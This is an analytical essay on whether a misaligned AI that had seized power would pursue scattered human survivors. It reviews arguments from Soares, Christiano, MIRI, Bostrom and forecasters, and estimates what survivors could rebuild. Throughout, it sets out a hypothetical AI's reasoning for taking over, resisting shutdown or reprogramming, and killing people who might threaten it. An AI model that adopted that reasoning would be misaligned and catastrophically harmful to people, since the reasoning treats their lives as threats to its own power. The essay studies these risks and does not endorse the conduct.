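# Would a Victorious Misaligned AI Hunt Down Human Survivors?

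## The question and the terms it needs

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which an artificial intelligence seizes effectively all power from humans. People who work on AI safety mostly ask how likely a takeover is and how to prevent it. A narrower question is whether, after a takeover, the AI would have any reason to seek out the remaining humans. In the scenario considered here, governments, power grids and supply chains have stopped working, most people are dead, and the survivors live in scattered groups with little contact between them.

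Killing human survivors and ignoring them could both disadvantage the AI very little. If so, the outcome depends on which disadvantage is smaller, and on whether the AI cares about these people for some other reason. It is therefore not enough to argue that a careful AI would kill them just to be safe because they would be so easy to kill, or that it would not bother because they would be so easy to ignore.

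A misaligned AI has goals that conflict with what its developers and other people want. It is victorious once it has completed a takeover, and it may be a group of AIs acting together. Survivors are the people still alive after a takeover that destroyed organized civilization.

### Takeover, mass death and extinction

People use "doom" for several different outcomes. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Axios, 2026) points out that some people mean extinction. Others include the collapse of civilization or a loss of human control over society.

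Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, defines takeover in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) as misaligned AIs seizing effectively all power, other than through deals with humans that the AIs largely honor. The definition leaves open how many people die, and Greenblatt guesses that extinction would follow about a quarter of the time. Extinction here means the death of every human. One forecasting tournament counted anything under 5,000 people alive as extinction, according to *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, an article from AISafety.info. That threshold is sensible for most purposes, but it would exclude the few thousand scattered survivors this report is about.

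Takeover, mass death and extinction are separate outcomes. Suppose an AI gradually comes to run the world's armies, banks and power stations, and one day stops taking orders. Nobody has died, but the takeover is complete because nobody can overrule the AI. Some years later it diverts most electricity and fuel to its own factories. Farming and transport fail, and 99% of people die. This is mass death on an unprecedented scale, but about 80 million people survive, many of them herders, fishers and small farmers who never depended much on the grid. Humans would go extinct only if something further caused every one of these groups to die out.

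Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, stress the gap between mass death and extinction. People live far apart and in different circumstances, and some would adapt, so an argument for extinction has to explain why survival fails everywhere. A convincing account of a very large disaster is not enough. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, likewise distinguish extinction from other outcomes a takeover might bring, such as humanity losing control over its future or everyone alive being disenfranchised. Pursuit, which means deliberately seeking out and killing survivors, is one possible explanation of how mass death would lead to extinction.

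### Why an AI might kill survivors, and what else it could do

Greenblatt gives three reasons people might die. Killing them may help the AI gain or keep power. They may be in the way of something else, above all industrial expansion (the rapid growth of the AI's factories, power plants and computers), which could make Earth uninhabitable as a by-product. Or the AI may simply want people dead. Greenblatt thinks this last motive is unlikely but possible, because humans feature so heavily in an AI's training that it could end up with odd preferences about them.

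In a footnote to *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gives two of these reasons: humans "might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources." If people die because the AI wants the planet's matter and energy, it doesn't have to hunt them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone, think this is the most likely ending. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a page of the book's online supplement, describes an AI that consumes the Earth in pursuit of some other end. If the AI wants people dead for its own reasons, it already has a motive to hunt them, and the only remaining question is how much effort and resources that would take. Whether an AI with no particular feelings about humans would hunt down the last of them depends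 mainly on whether they threaten it, which Bostrom's footnote treats as possible rather than certain.

In an earlier essay, *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Soares argued that the threat from humans is worth taking seriously. Having just built one superintelligence, they could build another if left alone, and the second might be a real problem for the first. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that a very powerful AI could make itself safe from humans using a negligible share of its resources. Soares's argument is somewhat weaker here because it assumes that humanity still has its chip factories and data centers. Scattered survivors have neither, so the argument applies to them only if they could regain such facilities.

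The dispute is over the residual threat, which is the chance that survivors later damage the AI's hold on power multiplied by how much the AI would lose if they did. The natural unit for the loss is a share of the AI's long-run resources, meaning all the matter and energy it could eventually use on Earth and in space. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group of survivors had a one-in-a-million chance of ever depriving the AI of a tenth of those resources. The residual threat would then be one ten-millionth of the total. If finding and killing the group used more than that, the AI would expect to lose more by pursuing them than by leaving them alone, even if it cared nothing for them.

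Instead of pursuing survivors, the AI could monitor them and step in only if they become dangerous. It could confine them somewhere they can live but cannot build anything that matters; Greenblatt mentions an AI that ruins the biosphere and keeps people alive in a shelter. Or it could ignore them, though its factories might still kill them by damaging their air and water. Soares doubts that monitoring is the easy course, because clever people would work to subvert it, while a commenter on the essay reckoned that even several AI guards for every living human would take very little of the AI's resources. The AI could treat groups differently, and it could later change whether it watches or shelters a group, but it could not reverse a decision to kill one after carrying it out.

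### Why an AI that has won would still guard its power

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is the usual explanation for why an AI that controls the whole planet and has no rivals might still worry about anything. An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps with something else. Bostrom claims that a few instrumental goals help with almost any final goal, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them.

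An AI whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi can calculate more of them with more computers. It will calculate none after someone switches it off, and probably none after someone gives it a different goal. It therefore has reason to gather resources, stay running and protect its goal, even if it has no fear of death or desire for power for its own sake. Bostrom adds that such an agent would have reason in many situations to eliminate potential threats.

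Bostrom imagines an agent that cares only about one small region of space. It would still have reason to collect resources from elsewhere and build ever stronger defenses around that region. This might continue indefinitely despite steeply falling returns, because new resources keep getting easier to acquire. Similarly, an agent that only wants to make 32 paperclips could keep checking forever that it had made 32, as long as nothing else it could do had a higher expected value. By that logic, even a tiny remaining threat justifies some effort if the AI has no better use for it. A victorious AI with other star systems to settle may have better uses, although an AI that large can presumably do more than one thing at a time.

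Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, formalized the idea. An agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events that ends in one of a fixed set of outcomes. Each strategy assigns a probability to each outcome, and this assignment is called a lottery. An agent has more power when it can choose from a larger set of lotteries. Tarsney assumes we don't know what the agent wants, and so draws the value it places on each outcome at random. Under three of four precise definitions of "larger", an agent with these random values is more likely to pick the branch that gives it more power.

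But Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of situations and still predict the random agent's choice. Agents can want different kinds of power. An agent that finds nearly every outcome excellent mainly wants protection against the few terrible ones, while one that finds nearly every outcome poor wants better odds of getting the few it prizes. An AI of the first kind is presumably the one to worry about here, since losing control to resurgent humans would be among its few bad outcomes. One agent's power also doesn't always reduce another's. Survivors reduce the AI's power only to the extent that they could prevent something it wants.

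Tarsney argues that instrumental convergence is most predictive when an agent can gain absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, or something close to it. A victorious AI is in that position. But in the same model, nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive as absolute power, which weakens the case that the AI would hunt down survivors. An AI that controls everything except a few thousand people in the mountains already has almost all the power it could have, so it would gain very little from the rest. It would take the remaining power if doing so required no effort or resources, but it might not otherwise.

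Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, attacks the thesis at an earlier point, arguing that an agent will not necessarily pursue something just because it would be useful. Money would serve many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad would not necessarily rob a bank even if sure of getting away with it, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. The argument for catastrophe requires agents that pursue power to a catastrophic degree, and Thorstad finds that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems establish that agents will do this. The objection is a serious reason to doubt that a takeover will happen. Most of it no longer applies after a takeover, since an AI that has seized everything has already shown that it will pursue power to that degree.

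It is still true, though, that agents can have several goals at once. An AI might take the world from humans and still have a very weak preference, for any reason, about whether they live or die. Christiano regards this as the crux. When the downsides are all tiny, even a tiny preference can outweigh them.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, so there is no guarantee that a sufficiently intelligent AI would come to care about people. Yudkowsky and Soares argue for the thesis in *Orthogonality*, another page of their book's supplement, with the example of someone who must sell tiny titanium cubes to feed a family. That person can work out very well how to make more cubes, and does not stop on realizing that cubes are dull. They then imagine a mind in which the same calculations drive action directly,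 with no family to feed. It could understand ethics well enough to ace an exam, but its understanding would have no effect on what it does. Since the thesis is about which goals are possible and not how likely they are, it cannot show that a victorious AI would be indifferent to survivors. It shows only that we could not count on the AI's intelligence to make it kind.

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, denies that either thesis fits large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots. Heylighen argues that living things must maintain themselves or die, so evolution gave them drives to do so, whereas language models take their goals from users' prompts and absorb human values from human text. The lack of a survival drive does little to answer Bostrom, whose pi-calculating AI also lacks one. Heylighen's stronger argument is that no physical computer could evaluate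 all the consequences that a realistic utility function, a single score for every possible outcome, would have to cover, so the relentless maximizer of these thought experiments cannot exist. That may be true, but an AI could fall far short of perfect maximizing and still recognize that being switched off would end its projects. If Heylighen is right about all AI, there would be no takeover, and the question of what happens to survivors would not arise.

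### What can vary, and what counts as evidence

Even if both theses are true, the answer depends on the kind of AI that has won, most obviously on how powerful it is. Christiano thinks a weak AI might find it hard to be sure that humans are harmless without killing them, whereas the danger they pose to a very powerful AI is negligible. "Victorious" therefore covers a wide range, from an AI that can barely hold on to what it took to one that nothing on Earth could threaten.

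Bostrom concedes that the existence of other powerful AIs, or even uncertainty about them, complicates the convergent reasons in ways nobody fully understands. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) considers how humans would fare in four cases. In the first, humans can punish a superintelligence. In the second, it is too strong to punish but must compete with rivals for what humans produce. The third removes the rivals, and the fourth, which is the bleakest, also removes the AI's long-term stake in humanity's future. The model covers people whose output is worth having, but scattered survivors would produce almost nothing an AI wants. Rivalry may therefore not protect them as it protects people in the model, and a rival might even make them more dangerous to the victorious AI by offering them help.

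How far ahead the AI plans also matters. An impatient AI, one that values the near future much more than the distant future, has little reason to fear a threat that survivors would need two centuries to assemble. It also has little reason to slow its factories to keep the air breathable.

No AI of this kind exists. According to Axios, the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that the systems of the time could not cause humanity to lose control, although Axios also notes recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously. Nobody can run the experiment, so the evidence consists of arguments like those above, forecasts, scenario studies and analogies. The forecasts are very uncertain. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, has put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% to 20%, but he says that anyone who offers such numbers is making a wild guess. Scenario studies such as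 *AI 2027*, a 2025 narrative in which the AI does go after the last survivors, describe one path in detail but don't show that it is probable. Analogies can leave out important differences. Soares points to horses, whose numbers collapsed once people had cars, and which survive today because some people like having them around. That is a fair picture of creatures that have stopped being useful, but human survivors, unlike horses, might be able to build a rival to the technology that displaced them.

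## Whether survivors would count as a threat

An AI that is indifferent to people might still pursue survivors if they could one day hurt it. Nate Soares has argued that people could do so by building another AI. Several teams in a large 2022 forecasting tournament thought that at least some people posed no such danger, because they live far from modern technology and have nothing to do with it. But Soares was writing about humanity as a whole, while the teams mostly had villagers and isolated tribes in mind. The survivors of a ruined civilization would probably include many villagers, but they might also include former computer chip designers.

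### The argument from a second superintelligence

Soares makes his argument in one short paragraph and a footnote of *But why would the AI kill us?*. Humanity alone might have no chance against a superintelligence, meaning an AI that far surpasses humans at more or less everything, but people might build a second one that endangers the first. The first AI could make all its infrastructure robust against whatever people build next, or it could get rid of the people. Soares thinks getting rid of them is probably easier, so an AI indifferent to humans would do that.

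The conclusion depends on every one of these steps. If people could not build a second superintelligence, or if the second could not harm the first, the AI would have no threat to prevent. If defending itself were easier than killing everyone, it would defend itself. And an AI that slightly preferred to keep people alive might accept some extra trouble to do so. The conclusion depends most on the comparison between killing and defending, and Soares does not estimate how hard either would be.

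He may not have felt the need to, because he offered the argument as an extra. He had already argued that an indifferent AI would burn the biosphere for fuel, or let it freeze after taking the sun's energy for other purposes. He considered those reasons sufficient, so he would expect survivors to die even if they were harmless. When Christiano criticized the essay, Soares agreed that he did not think about the subject much and said he had only meant to collect some basic points.

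Soares and Yudkowsky returned to the subject in their 2025 book. Two pages of its online supplement discuss how an AI would regard humans, and their arguments don't rely on humans being dangerous. *Resources for Chapter 5* leaves the AI's motive for wiping people out to the printed text. It argues that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem, and that an AI is unlikely to care about them even a little. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* adds that an AI with a few human-like drives would probably prefer an edited version of humanity to the original.

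Soares gave a similar reason when Spencer Greenberg interviewed him about the book in the podcast episode *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025). He said people would die as a side effect of the AI collecting more sunlight and running more computers, like ants under a skyscraper. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) similarly compares humans to orangutans, whose habitat people destroy because they want the land. In both comparisons, people harm the animals without fearing them. Builders kill the ants on the building site but ignore those in the next field. If the AI treats humans this way, survivors are in danger wherever it builds, which could eventually be everywhere on Earth, but it has no reason to look for them elsewhere.

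*The Problem*, a 2025 statement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), does argue that humans are dangerous. Soares is the institute's president and Yudkowsky co-founded it, although MIRI wrote the statement independently of their book. The statement calls humans "a potential threat and competitor to any ASI" (artificial superintelligence), on the grounds that they could at the very least build a second one with different goals. The second ASI wouldn't have to be on humanity's side, and MIRI thinks nobody knows how to build one that would be. Survivors who tried to make an ally and ended up with another misaligned AI would still have given the first one a competitor.

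MIRI also emphasizes that killing all its rivals would permanently remove the threat they pose to an AI, and thinks the AI is likely to do so if it has an easy way. That condition matters for scattered groups of survivors, because the AI would first have to find them. MIRI allows that an AI might be too powerful to see humans as threats, but thinks it would probably wipe them out anyway because its machinery would fill the Earth with waste and heat.

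### What remains of the argument after a collapse

Soares wrote about a humanity that had "just finished coughing up a superintelligence" and still had everything it needed to make another. In the interview with Greenberg, he described modern AIs as giant systems whose data centers use enough electricity to power a city for a year. A few thousand people with hand tools and some salvaged solar panels can't run such a system. They would have to rebuild an industrial base first, which makes them a very different threat from a company that can start another training run next month.

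Soares's argument gives the AI a reason to stop people from building a second superintelligence. The AI has already done most of this by destroying civilization, because losing the chip factories, data centers and power stations stops people for a long time, even if some survive. Killing the last few thousand people helps only if they could eventually undo the damage. The argument therefore supports disarming humanity much more strongly than exterminating it.

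Survivors might also have less reason to build another AI. Companies are building more and more capable AI because they expect to profit from it, and presumably many of the people involved think it will turn out fine. Survivors would have no market to sell to, and they would know that the last attempt killed nearly everyone they had ever met. Some might be desperate enough to try again anyway, thinking that another AI might beat the first one when no human weapon could. Their grandchildren, who would only have heard about the catastrophe, might see things differently.

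Even if survivors did build a second superintelligence, it probably wouldn't be much of a danger by then. If they needed a century to build it, the victorious AI would have had that century too. MIRI suggests picturing a superintelligence as, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock and think ten thousand times faster than people. In a century, such a nation would do a million years of thinking. MIRI adds that its technology would not advance ten thousand times faster, because experiments and construction would slow it down. Still, the survivors' AI would start on whatever computers they had managed to put together, while the victorious AI would long since have covered much of the planet with its own.

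Another of Soares's beliefs makes this problem worse for his argument. In his reply to Christiano, he said he didn't expect drawn-out fights between AIs over resources. He suspected that he and Christiano disagreed about how hard it is for a single AI to gain a decisive advantage, and he evidently thinks it is fairly easy. If a modest lead is enough for one AI to beat all the others, a lead of many decades should be more than enough to beat a latecomer.

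Soares could answer that the second AI could be a threat without winning. It might destroy something valuable before it lost, or demand a share of the resources in exchange for not fighting. It might also think of something its opponent had missed, despite having far fewer computers. Nobody has seen a conflict between two superintelligences, so it seems a mistake to be confident about how one would go. These possibilities make the danger more than zero but not large, and it shrinks the longer the survivors take to build the second AI.

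Soares also assumes that the AI has to choose between killing people and making its infrastructure robust against them. It might need robust infrastructure anyway, to protect itself from threats such as copies of itself that go wrong or rival AIs that it failed to destroy. One commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* similarly argued that the guards watching humans would just be more copies of the secure AIs and robots found everywhere else in the AI's society. If the AI already has such defenses, protecting itself against a few thousand farmers would take almost no extra effort. An AI that has only just won may not have built them yet, and until it does, it might face the choice Soares describes.

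For a stronger AI, Christiano guessed, without showing a calculation, that even a moderately advanced civilization could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to keep the chance of serious trouble from humanity much lower than one in a billion. His guess was about humanity in general, and scattered survivors would presumably be easier to guard against.

### What forecasters thought in 2022

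The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, and Rose Hadshar later wrote up the AI results with the institute. The 169 participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, whose record of accurate predictions is mainly on short-term questions about politics and economics. Participants worked in teams and, over four stages, argued about the questions, revised their estimates and wrote down the main reasons on each side. The organizers gave prizes to participants who offered good reasons. Since nobody can check a forecast about 2100 for many decades, they also rewarded participants for correctly predicting what the others would forecast, a method called "reciprocal scoring".

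The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction or cut the world's population below 5,000 by 2100, and the median AI expert gave a 3% chance. Both groups thought it more likely that AI would kill over a tenth of humanity within some five-year period before 2100, with medians of 2.13% for superforecasters and 12% for AI experts.

Dividing one figure by the other suggests that the superforecasters expected about 18% of AI catastrophes to kill nearly everyone, and the AI experts about 25%. For catastrophes by 2030, the same division gives only 1% and 6%, perhaps because the forecasters thought later AIs would be more capable of killing that many people. These ratios of medians are crude, because the median forecaster on one question may not be the median forecaster on the other.

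A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* gave a two-thirds chance that an AI which had taken over and killed more than 99% of people would go on to kill everyone. In a later edit, the commenter called both mass death and extinction notably less likely than that. Two-thirds is far above 18% or 25%, but it applies only after a much worse disaster. Most of the catastrophes in the tournament's wider category could leave billions of people alive, so the population would still have to fall much further to reach 5,000.

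Participants stopped updating their forecasts on October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Some teams doubted that AI would become powerful enough to matter, arguing that existing methods would not lead to human-level AI without another breakthrough, or that enthusiasts' bold predictions had been wrong before. Since then, AI has advanced much faster than the participants expected. The median superforecaster expected an AI to first win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, in 2035, and the median expert expected it in 2030. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

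This is a good reason to distrust the 0.38%, but it doesn't explain all of the forecasters' optimism. After the tournament, the organizers asked participants to suppose that cheap AI systems could completely replace human labor by 2070. The superforecasters who answered put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1%, up from their earlier 0.225%. Experts went from 2% to 6%. The follow-up question did not define extinction as fewer than 5,000 people, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Even so, most of these superforecasters seem to have thought humanity would very probably survive such systems at least until the end of the century.

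Hadshar also reports that the participants who best predicted everyone else's forecasts gave lower ones. Their median forecasts for extinction by 2100 were 0.088% among superforecasters and 0.24% among AI experts, although this top group included only five experts. The lower numbers deserve more trust if people who can predict their colleagues can also predict the future, but nobody knows whether this holds over such long periods. The superforecasters did better mainly at predicting one another, and Hadshar points out that they are a small circle who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

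A world with 4,000 people left would have counted as extinction, so the teams' written reasons are more useful than these numbers for the question of the last few thousand survivors. One team reasoned that an AI would not exterminate the world's raccoons, because they pose little or no threat to it, and that the same goes for people living tribal lives in places like Papua New Guinea. The team added that the rivals of an AI that attacked humanity would be "only a subset of humanity". Another team thought that an AI trying to avoid being turned off would be unlikely to see people on small islands or in jungle villages as a threat. A third pointed to the roughly ten thousand people in uncontacted tribes, who do not rely on the wider civilization at all. Several teams also thought that hunting such people down would take too much effort.

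Other teams did expect an AI to see humans as a threat. One imagined an AI that had learned to tamper with its own reward. It would expect people to shut it down or reprogram it when they noticed, and it could protect itself only by taking away their ability to do so. This is compatible with what the first team wrote about raccoons. The AI might attack engineers who could shut it down from the data center, but leave villagers in the highlands of Papua New Guinea alone because they have no way to do that.

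Soares's argument concerns a different danger, the emergence of a rival. An AI guarding against rivals has to worry about anybody who could learn to build computers, not only people who can switch it off. The comparison with raccoons fails here because raccoons will never build a computer. In the Greenberg interview, Soares said that humanity "started out naked in the savannah" and worked its way up to factories for computer chips. He also said that someone watching early primates bang rocks together would have had trouble foreseeing nuclear reactors. He was discussing the abilities that let people build a civilization, which he fears AI will automate, rather than survivors, but the point applies to them too. The forecasters' villagers are harmless because of what they have and know, and both can change.

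### Three groups of survivors

Suppose that forty hunter-gatherers live in a forest and had little contact with the outside world before the takeover. They are the sort of people the tournament teams described. Soares's argument doesn't apply to them as they are now, because they didn't help build the first superintelligence and couldn't help build a second. Any danger would have to come from their descendants, thousands of years later. Humans took about twelve thousand years to get from the beginnings of farming to a computer industry. To pursue the group out of fear that this would happen again, the AI would have to plan thousands of years ahead and also doubt that it could deal with a problem it had been able to see coming for that long.

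A community of three thousand people might farm a valley with oxen but still have a school and a library with textbooks on chemistry, electronics and computing. At first they would be about as harmless as the foragers. They couldn't make a chip or turn the AI off, so an AI that feared only being turned off could ignore them. But they would know that computers are possible and that somebody once used them to build an AI, which their ancestors needed centuries of experiment to learn. They could also read how some of it works. Soares's argument would apply to them later, if people can rebuild an industry from books and scrap. That would take time, because they would at least have to open mines and build furnaces and power stations first.

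The third group is two hundred people in a bunker, including engineers from a former AI company, with a generator, fuel for several years and a room full of servers. Soares's argument applies to them almost as he wrote it. They lack the equipment to train a large AI from scratch, but if they had saved a copy of a finished one, they could run it on far less. Their AI would still have only one room of servers, while the victorious AI would have the resources of a planet. The engineers might also cause trouble without a new AI, because they may know something about how the victorious one works. Some tournament teams expected an AI to attack specifically those people who could interfere with it.

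The bunker may be as remote as a village in Papua New Guinea, but distance alone is weak evidence that survivors are harmless. The teams' examples were people who live far away and have no industry, and they are harmless mostly because they have no industry. A submarine crew can also be very far from anywhere, and one team mentioned underwater forces among the militaries that might try to stop a misaligned AI.

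Soares and the tournament teams would probably agree that the engineers in the bunker could threaten the AI, since they belong to the subset of humanity that could be a rival. They might well agree that the foragers would not be a threat, at least for the next few thousand years. They would disagree about the farmers in the valley, who cannot threaten the AI now but have a fair amount of what they would need to become able to.

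### Harmless now and harmless later

The bunker is probably most dangerous in the first few years. Its servers wear out and nobody there can make new ones, the fuel runs low, and the engineers get old. They can teach their children to program, but the children will have fewer and fewer working machines to practice on. After thirty years, the bunker could be harmless without any action by the AI. The valley may become more dangerous over time, since each generation with good harvests can spare more people for the school and the workshop. An AI that looked only at present danger would act against the bunker and ignore the valley, and both choices might be mistakes.

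An AI that wanted a permanent guarantee would have a reason to kill the farmers too, because only dead people are certain never to become dangerous. This is why killing appeals to the AI in MIRI's version of the argument. But the guarantee holds only if the AI kills everyone. Suppose there are a hundred such valleys and the AI misses one. Killing the people in the other ninety-nine has lowered the odds that anybody rebuilds, perhaps by a lot, but the AI can't be sure it found every valley, so it still needs its defenses. If those defenses are good enough for one valley, they may well have been good enough for a hundred.

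Waiting is also risky for the AI, because the groups could merge. When the food in the bunker runs out, the engineers may join the farmers in the valley. The farmers would gain teachers who have worked with computers, and the engineers would gain food, helpers and pupils who can continue their work. Together they would be more dangerous than either group was alone. The argument that the AI's rivals are only a subset of humanity also depends on the AI being able to tell who is in that subset. Before the collapse it could have identified them by where they worked, but afterwards a chip designer might be tending animals in an ordinary village.

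## Whether survivors could rebuild computing or a rival AI

A surviving chip designer could endanger the victorious AI in three ways. She could help sabotage one of its installations. She could get an old computer running and start an AI model saved before the collapse. Or she could teach children whose descendants might one day make new chips and train a new AI on them. Sabotage could happen within days but would probably do little damage. Using old computers would take longer but could do more harm. Building a new chip industry would take longer than the designer's lifetime but could do the most harm, because it could eventually produce a rival AI, meaning one able to contest the victorious AI's control.

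### Sabotage

Sabotage takes no industry, so even a small group of survivors could do it if they lived near enough to the AI's installations. How much the AI would lose depends on how easily it can replace what they break. Suppose it has ten thousand equally valuable installations and survivors destroy one. The AI loses 0.01% of what it has, and if its economy doubles every year, it makes up the loss in about an hour and a quarter.

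That sum underestimates the damage survivors could do if some installations matter much more than others. Soon after the takeover, the AI might get some essential part from a single plant, and losing that plant could set it back by years. The human chip industry has bottlenecks of this kind, and an AI that took over the industry would have them too until it built alternatives. Even so, the survivors would only have delayed the AI, which would matter little to an AI with billions of years ahead of it unless someone else used the time to overtake it.

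So fear of sabotage gives the AI a good reason to guard the few sites it can't do without, and perhaps to keep people well away from them, but little reason to search distant mountains for people who have never been near one.

### Leftover computers and saved models

AI companies let anyone download some of their models. The download is mostly a file of parameters, the numbers set during training. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a drive the size of a phone. Many people and companies have copies, and survivors who searched the right offices might find one.

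To run the model at a useful speed, a computer has to hold all the parameters in fast memory. A trillion parameters require a server with about eight specialized AI chips, which draws roughly 10 kilowatts. Much smaller models run on an ordinary laptop, but they can do much less.

Electricity for one server would not be very hard to get. In a draft written in 2019 and 2020, Luisa Rodriguez, who researched civilizational collapse for the Forethought Foundation, describes a traditional windmill that researchers fitted with a generator. It produced over 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year, averaging nearly 6 kilowatts, so two such windmills would supply roughly enough power for the server when the wind blew. Civilians in the Bosnian War built floating generators out of car alternators.

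Survivors might also have some time to look for equipment before they had to focus entirely on finding food. In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?* (2020), Rodriguez thinks people could live on what is left in shops and warehouses for a "grace period" of a year to a decade or more, depending mainly on how many people share the supplies. Her list of useful leftovers includes computers that still work.

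The computers would eventually fail. A processor has no moving parts, and a spare one kept cool and dry could well start up after several decades. Fans and power supplies fail much sooner, and damp corrodes the contacts. Storage may be the more urgent problem. Flash drives hold data as trapped electric charge, which leaks away over the years if nobody powers them up. Magnetic tape can last for decades, but reading it requires a working tape drive. Survivors who understood this could keep copying the file to fresh drives for as long as they had them.

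Survivors could also repair some servers with parts from broken ones, which would slow the decline but not stop it. As a made-up example, a group that started with 64 working servers and lost half of the remainder every five years would have one left after 30 years.

Even all 64 would provide very little computing power by industry standards. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the largest operating AI data center, Colossus 2, had 946 megawatts of IT power, enough for about 95,000 of these servers. Survivors would need about 166,000 windmills of the kind Rodriguez describes to restart the whole data center, which the victorious AI would presumably have taken for itself anyway.

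Survivors might adjust a saved model a little, but training a comparable one would be far beyond them. A training run that used all of that data center for three months would take a single server almost 24,000 years.

Any AI model that survivors found would date from before the takeover. People had that same model then, with every data center on Earth to run it on, and they still lost. The model seems unlikely to do better on one server against an AI that has been improving ever since.

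AI companies have stronger models than the ones they release. Engineers who fled to a bunker with an unreleased model might therefore have an AI nearly as capable as the victorious one was on the day it won. They might even have a copy of the victorious AI, but the copy would probably have the same goals as the original, so running it would probably help the AI they were hiding from.

An old model might be worth more to survivors as a teacher. The science writer Lewis Dartnell said in a 2022 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization, that existing libraries are badly organized for people who have to start over. A book may describe how an industry does something now, but people starting with nothing need to know what to build first, and what to build with that. A model that could answer their questions would help a great deal for as long as the server lasted, and survivors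 could write down the answers.

### What it takes to make chips

Survivors who want to make chips first have to free enough people from growing food. Rodriguez estimates that with good tools, fertilizer and crop rotation, one farm worker could feed five other people, about as many as in Britain after its agricultural revolution. In a valley of 3,000 people, that would leave 2,500 who don't farm. Many of them would be children or too old for heavy work, and the rest would have to dig, build, weave, nurse and teach as well as make chips.

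Metal would be easier to get than it was the first time because, as Dartnell points out, people have already dug it up and it doesn't disappear. A thousand years from now, the rusted frame of a skyscraper would still be very rich ore. Rodriguez adds that salvaged parts can save centuries of work. The first precise metal screw took 200 to 300 years of improvement, but somebody who finds one in a ruined workshop can use it to cut many more.

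Smelting that metal takes a lot of heat in one place, which Dartnell thinks would be hard to supply with mirrors that concentrate sunlight. He expects oil to be hard to reach but says there is plenty of coal near the surface. Rodriguez notes that one American surface mine produced about 100 million tons of coal in 2018, twice what all of Great Britain produced in 1850. Charcoal is an alternative, and forests would soon spread over the abandoned fields. But A Happier World, a video channel that summarized the philosopher Will MacAskill's chapter on collapse, warns that easily accessible coal is running out and that even 80 million survivors would find it extremely hard to industrialize without it.

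Generating electricity on a small scale is simple once people know about magnets and copper wire. With coal, scrap metal and a few generators, survivors could have lamps, radios and machine tools. To get this far, they would mostly need hard work and a good manual.

Chips are made of silicon, and ordinary sand is mostly silicon and oxygen. Workers separate the two by heating quartz with carbon in an electric furnace at around 2,000°C. The resulting silicon is about 99% pure, but chips need far purer silicon. A chemical plant has to turn it into a gas, distill the gas repeatedly and then turn it back into a solid with less than about one foreign atom in a billion. Another plant melts this solid, grows it into a single large crystal and slices the crystal into thin wafers.

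Dartnell asked whether survivors could skip coal and go straight to solar panels, and concluded that they could not. Making the silicon in a solar panel requires basically the same technology as making a computer chip, and a society that can purify it must already have plenty of energy from another source.

The next step is lithography, which uses light to print the circuit pattern on the wafer. A chip plant coats the wafer with a light-sensitive layer, projects the pattern onto it, etches away the exposed or unexposed parts, and repeats this dozens of times with almost perfect alignment. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the machines that print the finest patterns. Each machine has around 100,000 parts from a large network of specialized suppliers. The plant also needs extremely clean air and water, very pure chemicals, and steady power.

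ASML employs more than 40,000 people, and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, employs more than 80,000. Survivors could manage with fewer because they wouldn't have to supply the whole world. But the number of skills they needed wouldn't fall nearly as fast as the number of chips, because even a plant that makes ten chips a year needs people who understand lenses and vacuum pumps. If survivors needed the same 120,000 people and could spare one person in a hundred for the work, they would need a society of 12 million. The real minimum may be much lower, but no country today, including those with hundreds of millions of people, makes the most advanced chips entirely with its own machines and materials.

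The three thousand people in the valley would need centuries to grow to 12 million. Rodriguez gave two growth rates in her interview with Wiblin and Harris (2021), *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*. At the fastest rate the world has ever seen, about 2.2% a year in the 1960s, a population grows tenfold in roughly a century. At the pace of earlier farming societies, the same growth takes about 240 years. The valley would reach 12 million after about 380 years at the faster rate and after more than 850 at the slower one. If a hundred such valleys joined together, they could reach it in 170 years at the faster rate or 380 at the slower one.

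Rodriguez also tried to work out which skills a collapse would destroy. She counted people with doctorates in chemistry and found that plenty would still be alive if 99% of humanity died. She expected the world to lose some critical jobs for certain only if around 99.99% died, which would leave 800,000 people. She also found it reassuring that the most useful knowledge tends to be the most widespread. For example, far more people know about germs than can perform brain surgery, and knowing about germs saves more lives.

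This is a good reason to think that survivors could stay alive and farm well. It is a much weaker reason to think they could make chips, because chip-making depends on knowledge that few people have. No single person knows how to run even a power grid, as Rodriguez says, and running a chip plant is harder. Small groups also tend to lose difficult skills over time, because most pupils end up a little worse than their teacher and a small group has few pupils who might do better.

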